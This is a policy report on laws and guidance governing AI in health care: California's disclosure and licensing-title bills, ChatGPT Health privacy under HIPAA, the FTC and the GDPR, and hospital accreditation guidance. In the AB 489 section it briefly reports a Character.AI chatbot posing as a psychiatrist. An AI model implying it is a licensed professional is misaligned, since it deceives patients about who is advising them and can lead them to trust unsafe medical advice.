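California lets health care providers use AI but has two laws on telling patients about it, whereas Illinois keeps AI out of therapy. Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires providers to label certain messages written by generative AI. Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed professional.

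### Who must give notice, and how

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) applies to hospitals and other health facilities, clinics, solo doctors and group practices, but not to the companies that supply the software or to OpenAI when someone at home asks ChatGPT about a symptom.

The duty covers written and spoken messages that generative AI produces about "patient clinical information", which means information about a patient's health status. A message about a biopsy or a change of dose counts, while bills and appointment reminders do not. Legislators amended the bill to add this limit, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024). The Board, which licenses and disciplines doctors, supported the bill.

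The place of the notice depends on the medium:

| Form of message | Where the notice goes |
|---|---|
| Letters, emails and other occasional messages | Prominently at the beginning of each one |
| Chat and other continuous online exchanges | Prominently on screen throughout |
| Audio | Spoken at the start and at the end |
| Video | Prominently on screen throughout |

The notice must indicate that generative AI produced the message, and the message must explain clearly how to contact a human provider, an employee or another appropriate person. JD Supra's *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* notes that the duty applies to each message, even if the patient has had AI-generated ones before. A clinic therefore cannot rely on one general notice at registration. It does not have to name the model or disclose how often it errs.

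The state enforces AB 3030 against licensed hospitals and clinics through its existing powers over them, and the Medical Board or its osteopathic counterpart enforces it against doctors. Mondaq's *California Passes Novel Law Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* notes that AB 3030 lists no penalties of its own. The law also contains no private right of action, so a patient who never received a notice would have to complain to a regulator or find another law to sue under.

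### One test result, sent two ways

Suppose a woman takes lisinopril, which can raise potassium, and a blood test shows a potassium level of 5.8. She asks through her clinic's online portal whether the result matters. A doctor would normally want to repeat the test within days, because too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. The clinic's AI drafts a friendly reply saying that the level is slightly high and that the clinic will check it again in three months.

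If the clinic sends the draft directly, it must put the notice at the top and tell her how to reach a person. She might then call, and a nurse might catch the mistake. An inspector can check compliance by looking at the message. Even with the notice, the clinic could break another rule if it let software interpret the result and decide what to do next. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that only a licensed human may practise medicine in the state and that AI may not diagnose or treat patients.

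AB 3030 waives both the notice and the contact instructions if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the communication. If a physician glances at the same draft for four seconds and clicks "send", the patient receives the same wrong advice under her doctor's name and has less reason to question it.

The physician probably did not qualify for the exemption. The draft takes half a minute to read at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. But the act does not define a review, set a minimum time for one or require the clinic to keep a record of it. The Medical Board would probably need the portal's logs to prove a violation, and would need a reason to request them. A patient who does not know that AI wrote the message is unlikely to provide that reason. The reviewer can be any licensed or certified health professional, not just the patient's own doctor.

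A good argument for the exemption is that careful review protects the patient better than a label does, and the exemption rewards clinics that pay for that review. The physician still owes the patient competent care, so approving the potassium message could be malpractice whether or not the message needed a notice.

The argument depends on reviewers catching errors, which they don't always do. Assembly member Bonta, who wrote AB 489, cited a 2023 study in support of another bill, AB 1979. In the study, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased model. AB 1979, which was pending when the Medical Board analysed it in August 2026, would require providers to take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals can still exercise independent judgement when they use clinical decision support. A clinic that expected its doctors to approve a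 draft every few seconds would have trouble meeting that standard.

### AB 489 and the appearance of a licence

California already restricted titles such as "doctor" to people with the right licence. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), those laws explicitly covered only misrepresenting individuals or corporations as medical providers, so it was unclear whether they applied to AI.

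The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) lets licensing boards enforce the title restrictions against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the restricted terms in its advertising or functionality. It also prohibits any term, letter or phrase implying that a licensed human is providing the system's care, advice, reports or assessments. Both rules apply to technology companies, which AB 3030 does not cover.

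The relevant board can seek a court order against an offender. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, so if a chatbot calls itself a doctor in thousands of conversations, its maker could be liable for thousands of violations. The act does not expressly give injured users a right to sue.

Character.AI's Emilie, the chatbot character that posed as a psychiatrist in Pennsylvania, would be an easy case under AB 489. The "AI Doctor" that Freyer and colleagues examined is a harder case. Users can tell from its name that no human is answering, so the second rule may not apply, but the word "doctor" could still breach the older title restrictions. A clinic that sent the potassium message without review and signed it with the doctor's name might violate both AB 489 and AB 3030.

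AB 489 does not require a chatbot to disclose that it is AI or to give sound advice, so a company can comply even if its chatbot tells someone with a dangerous potassium level to wait three months.

### Texas and Italy

Texas treats review and notice as separate duties. Under its Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, health care practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes must tell their patients and must review the records that the AI creates. Diagnostic purposes include recommending treatment based on a patient's medical record. In Texas, the physician in the example would therefore probably have to tell the woman about the AI even after a thorough review. The physician would probably not have to tell her if the software only polished the wording of the physician's own advice. California specifies more exactly where a notice must appear, but its exemption removes many notices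 that Texas would require.

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 goes further and, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, requires providers to tell patients whenever they use AI in their care. The EU's AI Act requires a notice only when people deal directly with an AI system.

### When do doctors owe patients notice?

Ordinary medical law often does not require doctors to tell patients that AI is involved. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that there is little case law and that informed consent doctrine does not necessarily oblige doctors to disclose AI in most cases.

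Mello, Char and Xu proposed an ethical test in *JAMA* in 2025, focusing on tools that a human oversees. Their starting point, quoted in Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), is that doctors must disclose what would matter to a reasonable patient's decision to accept care. In surveys they cited, 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with a doctor relying on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified of its use. Yet doctors do not usually mention other aids that affect treatment, such as software that reads electrocardiograms.

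Their framework, which Mello summarizes as "Ask, tell, or neither?" in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, depends on two questions. The first is how great the risk of physical harm is, given how likely errors are to reach patients and how severe the harm could be. The second is whether patients have a meaningful chance to act on the information, by opting out or changing what they do. A hospital might therefore ask patients' permission to use one tool, tell them about another and not mention a third.

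Mello and colleagues thought disclosing every tool was impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode their trust, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*. Physicians in focus groups described in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* were similarly concerned about overload. A bioinformatician in the groups asked whether surgeons should also need permission for each type of suture.

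Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, propose going further than California's rules. Hospitals would have to disclose even low-risk tools in writing, on a website or in general patient materials. Patients would have to agree to the use of intermediate-risk tools, such as software that records a consultation and drafts the notes. High-risk tools would require informed consent, with a discussion of risks, benefits and alternatives, as would intermediate-risk tools if refusing them could increase the danger to the patient.

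Stein and colleagues based this partly on interviews with 20 members of patient and family councils in one hospital network. On a five-point scale, council members strongly supported informing all patients about AI (4.48) but were close to neutral on a right to opt out (3.33). The group was small, highly educated and almost entirely white, so these scores are weak evidence of what patients in general think. Stein and colleagues also reject the comparison with asking a colleague for advice, because AI tools are harder to explain, often lack consistent proof of benefit and usually appear without the doctor requesting them. They think withholding notice because it might upset patients is paternalistic.

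The two approaches differ more over tools that patients never see than over the potassium message. Mello and colleagues' questions seem to support telling the woman, because a mistake could hurt her and she could ask for a second test. Stein and colleagues would be especially wary of the four-second approval. They move a tool into a higher tier if clinicians tend to accept its output uncritically, since human review then provides little real oversight. California, by contrast, drops the notice requirement when a human reviews the message.

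### How patients react

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, tested whether disclosing AI use puts patients off. In late 2023 they surveyed members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in North Carolina, and 1,455 of 2,511 responded. The members read imaginary exchanges about a prescription refill, a side effect and a scan that might show cancer. Either doctors or GPT-3.5 had written the replies. Regardless of who wrote a reply, the researchers labelled it as human-written, labelled it as AI-written, or gave no label.

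Respondents rated the AI's replies higher, by 0.30 points out of five for satisfaction and 0.43 for feeling cared for. But they were 0.13 points less satisfied with replies labelled as AI than with those labelled as human, and 0.09 points less satisfied than with unlabelled ones. The shares satisfied were 78% for replies labelled as AI, 82% for those labelled as human and 81% for unlabelled ones. There was no sign that the label's effect depended on how serious the subject was.

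A loss of three or four percentage points is a weak reason to keep patients uninformed. The respondents were volunteers judging invented messages, though, and a worried patient might react more strongly to a real one. Unlabelled and human-labelled replies scored similarly, perhaps because people assume a human wrote a message unless told otherwise. If so, California's exemption lets many patients go on wrongly believing that a human wrote their messages.

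In a follow-up survey comparing five disclosures, the most popular was "written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools", with 33% of first choices. A California clinic could not use this wording for an unreviewed message, because it does not indicate that generative AI wrote the text.

Satisfaction does not show whether a warning makes anyone safer. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) had people ask voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa about medical problems that had previously produced potentially harmful advice. Some participants also received a warning not to act before talking to a physician. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) report in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* that these participants were significantly more likely to contact a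 health professional, but they also cite research in which disclaimers had little effect. A warning that tells people what to do may well work better than a bare statement that AI wrote the text, so AB 3030's contact instructions could matter more than its label.

### The disappearing disclaimer

People who consult a general-purpose chatbot at home get no notice under AB 3030, so they depend on the warnings companies build in. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) is the study of disappearing disclaimers that EMARKETER reported. It tested each model three times on 500 common medical questions and searched the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional.

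The share of answers with a disclaimer was 26.3% for 2022, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and depends heavily on mental health questions, where 80.7% of its answers had a disclaimer. Among the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included one. Across all years, disclaimers were rarer in answers about emergencies (4.8%) than in those about managing symptoms (14.1%), though the reverse would make more sense if their purpose is to prevent serious harm.

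The team also reported that disclaimers for medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model that included disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the image type.

Newer studies give very different rates, mostly because they count different things. Reis and colleagues sent 227 real patient questions to four models in July 2025 and counted advice to see a professional. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, collected 35,055 mental health answers from 41 models and counted both referrals and disclaimers. *Challenges of Auditing* looked only for sentences in which OpenAI's models used "I can't" or "I cannot" to limit their role. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* checked 300 answers about low back pain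 for health disclaimers.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 models | Statement that the model is not a professional | 0.97% |
| Reis and colleagues | Advice to see a professional, sometimes only if symptoms persist | 97% |
| Flathers and colleagues | Advice to see a professional | 85% |
| Flathers and colleagues | Statement that the model is not qualified | 11% |
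| *Challenges of Auditing*, GPT-5.3 | "I can't" or "I cannot" | 6% in ChatGPT, 0.8% in ChatGPT Health |
| *Challenges of Auditing*, GPT-5.4 | "I can't" or "I cannot" | 25% in ChatGPT, 42% through the API |
| Low back pain study | Health disclaimers | 83% for text questions, 28% for images |

Flathers and colleagues asked only about mental health, where disclaimers were always more common, so the 11% does not show that disclaimers have recovered. The rate was below 2% in 21 of the 41 models. Most chatbots now seldom say they are unqualified but very often tell people to see a doctor. Telling people to see a doctor is arguably more useful, provided the advice conveys the right urgency. The chatbots in the triage tests usually recommended a doctor too, and their errors were about how soon the patient should see one.

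### Notice without a choice

AB 3030 requires that patients be notified, but it doesn't require their consent. Meaningful consent would require a patient to understand the risks and alternatives and be free to refuse. The woman with high potassium learns that AI wrote the message and how to contact a person, but the act gives her no right to have a doctor write to her instead and sets no deadline for the person she contacts to respond.

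Adding a consent form might not help. In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) criticize "front-door consent", in which patients must accept a clinic's terms or go without its care. Someone who lives near only one clinic, or whose insurance covers only one, would sign. They distinguish tools patients can sensibly choose, such as a chatbot that screens for depression before a therapy appointment, from those built into the clinic, such as automatic sepsis warnings. They argue that neither notice nor consent can excuse a hospital for using a tool without good evidence that it is safe and effective, because patients cannot assess or repair its faults.

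A notice can still help when refusal is impossible. It may prompt the woman to ask whether her doctor has seen the result, and she can cite the notice if she later complains. But if the clinic is her only source of care and nobody there answers her call, she still has the wrong advice and no one to ask about it.

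## ChatGPT Health and the privacy of medical records

When a clinic uses AI to write to a patient, HIPAA still limits what the clinic can do with the patient's record. But HIPAA usually does not cover copies that patients send to an AI company themselves, as ChatGPT Health invites them to do. ChatGPT Health users depend largely on OpenAI's promises for privacy, and the company narrowed one of the most important of these promises in November 2026.

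### What OpenAI offers

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a separate area of ChatGPT, open to a limited group of users. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), the company promised "enhanced privacy" there and said it would not train its foundation models on the conversations. Users could link Apple Health, apps such as MyFitnessPal and Weight Watchers, and medical records through b.well, which runs a health data network. According to an early OpenAI help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, the product was not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and only adults in the United States could connect medical records.

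OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place in ChatGPT outside the separate health area. On 23 July, OpenAI began releasing a new version, called Health in ChatGPT, to adults across the United States. It can use connected records in any conversation. For example, someone who asks for a restaurant may get a suggestion that takes account of a food allergy in their records.

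OpenAI's current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, lists the sources that users can connect: Apple Health, its Android equivalent Health Connect, the patient portals of many US hospitals, the clinic chain One Medical and the testing company Function Health. Fitness apps and wearables can share data through Apple Health or Health Connect. ChatGPT can read connected hospital records but cannot change them.

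| | January 2026 | July 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Waiting list; not in the EEA, Switzerland or the UK | US adults, on the web and iPhones | US users, also on Android and desktop |
| Where ChatGPT uses the data | Separate area | Any conversation | Any conversation |
| Training on connected records | No | No | No |
| Training on conversations that use them | No | No, whatever the user's settings | Yes, if the user's settings allow it |

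The last row shows the most important change. In July, OpenAI promised not to train on conversations that used connected records, "regardless of the model-training setting you choose". OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, permits training on these conversations and on content derived from the records if the user's settings allow it. The company says this will make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant. The model-training setting is on by default, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), an anonymous blog post that cites OpenAI's documentation. Users can turn it off, but this does not undo past training.

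OpenAI still promises not to train on the synced records themselves, but this protects little because a conversation about a test result normally contains the result. The company also used to rule out using these conversations to target advertisements. Its new notice rules this out only for the synced data, although it does not say that OpenAI uses the conversations for advertising.

The default permissions have also changed. In July, ChatGPT asked before using connected records unless the user had chosen to always allow access. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general plugin setting, which allows "low-risk actions" by default. A new user who keeps the default settings may therefore see fewer permission requests.

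If a user disconnects a hospital account, OpenAI deletes the synced records within 30 days, but details mentioned in conversations remain until the user deletes those conversations too. ChatGPT can also save memories from health conversations if its memory feature is on.

### Why HIPAA stops at the upload

Suppose a blood test shows that a man has hepatitis C, a liver infection that carries a stigma. His hospital can share the result for treatment, payment and its own operations without asking him each time, but HIPAA restricts most other uses. If the hospital hires a software company to store the result or draft a message about it, the company must sign a business associate agreement. This contract sets out what the company may do with patients' information and requires it to protect the information, report breaches and hold subcontractors to the same terms. The US health department can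 also penalize the company directly for violating HIPAA.

OpenAI can be that software company. It sells ChatGPT for Healthcare to hospitals and other organizations, and says the product supports HIPAA compliance. In September 2026 it announced tools that let these organizations connect ChatGPT to authorized patient records (Broderick, 2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*).

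If the man connects his own hospital account to ChatGPT at home, HIPAA does not protect the result ChatGPT receives, as Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen explains in Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026). HIPAA regulates certain organizations, not medical information as such. OpenAI is not the man's health care provider or insurer, and in this case it acts for him rather than for either of them. OpenAI also does not offer a business associate agreement for the consumer product.

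The hospital normally cannot refuse to send the result to the app just to keep it protected by HIPAA. Future of Privacy Forum's *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence* describes the federal rules against information blocking, which penalize organizations that keep electronic records from people entitled to them. Federal law therefore helps the man move his records to an app but does little to protect them there.

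HIPAA does bind a doctor who pastes the same result into a consumer chatbot. The doctor may violate it by giving a patient's data to a company that has not signed an agreement. Genevieve Kanter warned about this in 2023 in USC Price School's *Why doctors using ChatGPT are unknowingly violating HIPAA*.

The similar product names make these distinctions harder to follow. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Healthcare the day after ChatGPT Health, and a reporter for The Verge found that many interviewees confused the two. Someone who has heard that ChatGPT can comply with HIPAA could easily assume that this includes the version on their phone.

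### What US law still requires

JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI* concluded that OpenAI's internal policy, not regulation, governs the data in ChatGPT Health. This slightly overstates the case, because consumer protection law can make a privacy policy enforceable and some states have laws on health data that HIPAA doesn't cover.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If OpenAI promised not to sell medical records and then sold them, the FTC could bring a deception case and seek an order requiring the company to stop the practice and delete data. In 2022 the FTC also required WW, the company behind Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data collected from children without their parents' consent. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act unless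 the company has also broken a specific rule or an earlier order.

A company can also change its promise instead of breaking it. The day after the launch, Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center warned in EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) that ChatGPT "can change the terms of its service at any time". The November notice supports that warning.

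The FTC has treated some changes of this kind as illegal when they apply to data people have already handed over. In 2023 it took action against the genetic testing company Vitagene, partly because Vitagene had changed its policy to allow wider sharing of existing customers' data without properly notifying them or getting their consent. OpenAI's notice does not distinguish between conversations before and after 19 November. If OpenAI trained on the older conversations without clear new consent from users, the Vitagene case would give the FTC a reasonable basis for a complaint. For later conversations, a complaint would depend more on how clearly OpenAI had told people about the change.

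The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers personal health records outside HIPAA, meaning electronic records that can draw health information from several sources and are managed mainly for the individual. ChatGPT Health seems to fit this definition, since it combines hospital records with data from phones and wearables. A result that someone pastes into an ordinary chat fits less well. The health care law firm Hooper Lundy also writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic launch health focused version of consumer LLMs* that the rule may apply to such tools.

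After a breach, the company has 60 days to notify the people affected, the same limit as a hospital. If the breach affects 500 people or more, it must notify the FTC at the same time. A disclosure the user did not authorize counts as a breach, even if no hacker was involved. In 2023 the FTC enforced the rule for the first time, against GoodRx, a prescription discount company that had shared users' health information with Facebook, Google and others. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million. The rule meets all the conditions for enforceability, but it deals with data that has already been exposed and places few limits on the company's own use of the records.

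### Washington's stricter consent rule

Washington's My Health My Data Act has applied to most companies since March 2024. Companies need consent to collect or process health data unless they must do so to provide a product or service the consumer requested. Consent must be a clear, voluntary act for a specific purpose, and accepting general terms of use does not count. Consumers can have their data deleted, and companies need a signed authorization to sell it. OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that some information in ChatGPT Health may fall under this law and a similar one in Nevada.

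The Washington act may conflict with the new approach to training. OpenAI needs to process the hepatitis result to explain it to the man, but it does not obviously need to train a general model on the conversation. If training requires separate consent, a setting that stays on unless he finds it and turns it off seems a poor substitute for that consent. OpenAI might reply that he agreed when he connected his records, or that it removes identifying details before training. If it gave the second reply, it would have to address the risk, reported by Hooper Lundy, that someone could re-identify the records by combining them with other data.

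Washington's attorney general and consumers can both enforce the act, but a consumer's claim goes through the state's consumer protection act, which requires an injury to business or property. Someone whose leaked diagnosis caused embarrassment but no financial loss might therefore have no claim. Nevada leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

Such laws have been harder to pass in other states. New York's legislature approved a health privacy bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. How well a conversation is protected can therefore depend on where the user lives.

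### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

In early October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, then reported that the agency had sent formal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) summarizes the details, most of which came from one unnamed source. The FTC sent the demands, each more than 50 pages long, on 14 October. They ask for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also planned to make senior executives testify about their products.

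OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Safety incidents prompted the inquiry, and none of the reported requests is specifically about medical records. The FTC issued its demands five weeks before the November notice. But it has asked for both marketing material and privacy policies, which it would normally compare to build a case for deception.

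### Court orders for conversations

A court can order a company to hand over conversations it has promised to keep private. In the copyright case that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The duty to keep new data ended that September. In November 2025 the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations after removing identifying details, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

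Those conversations predate ChatGPT Health, and a court might treat connected medical records more cautiously. But the case shows that litigation can override a promise to delete conversations, even when the user isn't a party to it. Someone who described a rare disease, a job and a home town in the same conversation may also be identifiable after names are removed.

Courts can also obtain hospital records protected by HIPAA. A hospital may disclose what a judge's order expressly covers. If it receives only a lawyer's subpoena, it generally needs assurance that someone has tried to notify the patient or has sought a protective order. OpenAI's health notice allows disclosure to comply with a legal obligation or "to protect against legal liability", but contains no comparable promise to notify the user first. Smalley, a reporter for The Record, quoted a critic who asked in January whether the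 company would simply turn the information over and whether users would know.

### Health data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects health data whether a hospital or a chatbot company holds it. ChatGPT Health is available only in the United States, and stricter privacy law elsewhere is a plausible reason. But someone in Milan can paste a hepatitis result into ordinary ChatGPT, and the GDPR then applies to OpenAI.

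Under EU law, the company needs a legal basis for any use of personal data, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh. For health data it also needs an exception to a general ban on processing, and the most obvious one for a consumer chatbot is explicit consent. The user must be able to accept one purpose and refuse another, so agreeing to have a result explained does not amount to agreeing to have the data used for training. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a box ticked in advance is not valid consent. A training setting that is on by default would have the same weakness if the company relied on it as consent.

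People can also withdraw consent and ask for erasure. OpenAI can delete a conversation from its servers fairly easily, but removing its influence from a trained model is much harder. Training adjusts billions of numbers slightly in response to each piece of text, so the model usually doesn't store the man's diagnosis in any single place. The surest method is to retrain the model without the conversation, which is very expensive. Developers can also try "unlearning", which adjusts the model to behave as though it had never seen the text, but it is difficult to prove that this has removed everything. They can also filter the model's replies, but this leaves the model itself unchanged.

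In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, said in an opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The developer has to show that the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. If the training was unlawful, authorities can order corrective measures, which may include deleting the model. The opinion does not settle how a company should respond when one person asks for erasure, and an authority would be unlikely to order the deletion of a major model over a single conversation. In practice, keeping a conversation out of training is much more effective than trying to have it erased afterwards.

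### Italy's action against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first in the EU to apply these rules to ChatGPT. In March 2023 it temporarily prohibited OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, citing among other things the apparent lack of a legal basis for training and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding an age check, giving people more information and letting them object to the use of their data for training.

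In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Garante concluded that OpenAI had trained on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had not been transparent enough and had not notified the authority of a data breach in March 2023. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026.

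The best-known GDPR penalty against a chatbot company has no effect unless a higher court reverses that judgment. The case concerned personal data in general, so it would not have answered every question about medical records. The temporary ban of 2023 achieved more than the fine because it gave OpenAI an immediate commercial reason to change the product. No US privacy regulator has used a comparable power against ChatGPT, although the FTC can ask a court for an injunction.

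### Why patients might share their records anyway

Patients have good reasons to want a copy of their records and to use it as they choose. US health organizations must generally release test results to patients immediately, often before a doctor has commented on them. Gulf Today's *An AI assistant can interpret those lab results for you* (2025) cites a survey in which 96% of patients wanted immediate access even if their provider had not yet reviewed the results. It also describes a patient who asked Claude to explain abnormal values and felt less anxious while waiting for the doctor. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* (2026), 19% of US adults use chatbots to interpret lab or other test results.

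A chatbot with the full record can also compare a new result with older ones, which someone with several illnesses and doctors may find hard to do alone. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) pointed out that people were already uploading test results to ChatGPT before the health product existed. For them, the extra encryption may be a modest improvement.

b.well's *With New Tech Comes Curiosity and Questions* argues that consumer privacy rights reach some areas that HIPAA does not. The company earns money from this exchange of data, but the point is partly right. HIPAA lets patients see their records and request corrections, yet it gives them no general right to have a hospital delete them. Washington's law does give consumers a right to deletion.

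It is hard for people connecting an account to judge the risks. Ajunwa, Parikh and Cohen (2026) warn in *When Patients Share Everything With an AI Chatbot* that uploading unfiltered health records may lead to privacy violations, discrimination and wider health disparities. A full record may include a past pregnancy, a psychiatric diagnosis or a relative's genetic disease that is irrelevant to the user's question. More data also does not guarantee safe advice, given the emergencies missed in the triage test. Critics have asked courts to suspend the product.

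The man with hepatitis C could type in only the relevant result, without his name or the rest of his history, turn off model training and use a temporary chat. He would still get most of the explanation while revealing much less about himself. But these steps are not a good substitute for legal protection, because they rely on sick people understanding settings that OpenAI can change.

### Proposals in Congress

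Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor who chairs the Senate's health committee, introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act in November 2025. It would direct the health department, in consultation with the FTC, to write privacy, security and breach rules for companies that handle health information but aren't covered by HIPAA, such as makers of health apps and smartwatches. The rules would be at least broadly comparable to HIPAA's.

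This would address the gap more directly than another set of voluntary promises. ChatGPT Health would be an obvious candidate for regulation, since OpenAI designed it to collect medical records. A test result that someone pastes into a general-purpose chatbot is a harder case, and would depend largely on how the department defined the companies and information covered. If the rules reached only dedicated health products, a company could again benefit from offering the same help without calling it a health product.

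HIPAA is also an imperfect template for chatbot rules. Congress designed it around health care and insurance, and it lets organizations use records for many routine purposes without new consent. Anyone writing a rule for consumer chatbots would need to decide whether training on health records counts as a routine purpose. Requiring separate, opt-in consent for training would protect people better and still let them send their records wherever they liked.

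A general privacy law is the other option. The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 would have covered health information along with other sensitive data, but it lapsed without a vote in either chamber. Lawmakers disagreed over whether a federal law should override stronger state ones and whether individuals should be able to sue. A weak federal law could override Washington's consent rule and its private right of action.

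Cassidy's bill went to the Senate's health committee. Like the Healthy Technology Act, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

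## Hospital rules: the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published guidance that asks hospitals to check that AI tools read patient records correctly. HIPAA limits who may see a patient's record but does not require this check. The guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training.

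### Why an accreditor's advice matters

The Joint Commission is a nonprofit that inspects hospitals against its own standards, usually about every three years. Hospitals must meet federal health and safety conditions to be paid by Medicare, the public insurance program for older and disabled people. Accreditation from an approved body such as the Joint Commission generally counts as proof that they meet these conditions, so hospital managers take notice of what it publishes.

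The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians, had 3,000 members by June 2025, according to AONL's *Joint Commission, Coalition for Health AI partner for AI guidance* (2025). Its members include hospitals and technology companies such as Microsoft and Google. The Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with CHAI that aimed to bring AI guidance to over 80% of US health care organizations and programs.

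The guidance is voluntary and non-binding, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. It is not part of the accreditation standards, so a hospital cannot lose its accreditation simply for ignoring it. The Joint Commission could turn parts of it into standards later.

### What a hospital would check before use

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot that answers clinicians' questions from the patient record. It would use retrieval-augmented generation to answer from the patient's notes, test results and letters, and would link to the passages it used. This could save a lot of reading. But if a surgeon asks whether a patient has ever reacted badly to an antibiotic, the chatbot might reply "no known allergies" when a scanned letter from another hospital describes a severe reaction to penicillin.

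The guidance recommends a formal governance structure that is led by someone with technical expertise and reports regularly to the hospital's board. An existing committee can do this work. In this hospital, the patient safety committee might decide to let the chatbot find facts in the record but not recommend treatment.

The privacy and security elements partly restate HIPAA, including the need for a business associate agreement with the supplier. They also cover encryption, access controls and regular security tests. The hospital would check that the chatbot never mixes up patients and never shows clinicians notes they could not open themselves. HIPAA does not protect properly de-identified data, so the contract has to settle whether the supplier may train on it. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest that hospitals prohibit re-identification and reserve the right to audit and penalize suppliers.

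The guidance is vaguer about patients, who should be notified "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care. California's notice law would not settle whether patients must be notified in this case, because the chatbot writes to clinicians.

To assess risk and bias, the hospital would ask the supplier how and on which patients it tested the chatbot, and what failures it knows of. It would then test the chatbot on its own records. Two clinicians could prepare 300 questions, including some that involve scanned letters, outdated drug lists and patients with similar names, and find the answers by hand. The committee should compare results between groups of patients. For example, people who have moved between hospitals may have more scanned documents, and the chatbot may miss more of their history.

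Finally, the hospital would train its staff for each role. The most important lesson about this chatbot is that a patient may have an allergy even if the chatbot finds no record of one. Clinicians also need to open the linked passage before acting on an answer.

### The federal disclosure rule

A hospital can do these checks properly only if the supplier gives it enough information. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required some suppliers to provide that information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification program for electronic record software. The program is voluntary for software makers, but hospitals rely on certified software to participate in some Medicare programs. According to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*,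 certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals.

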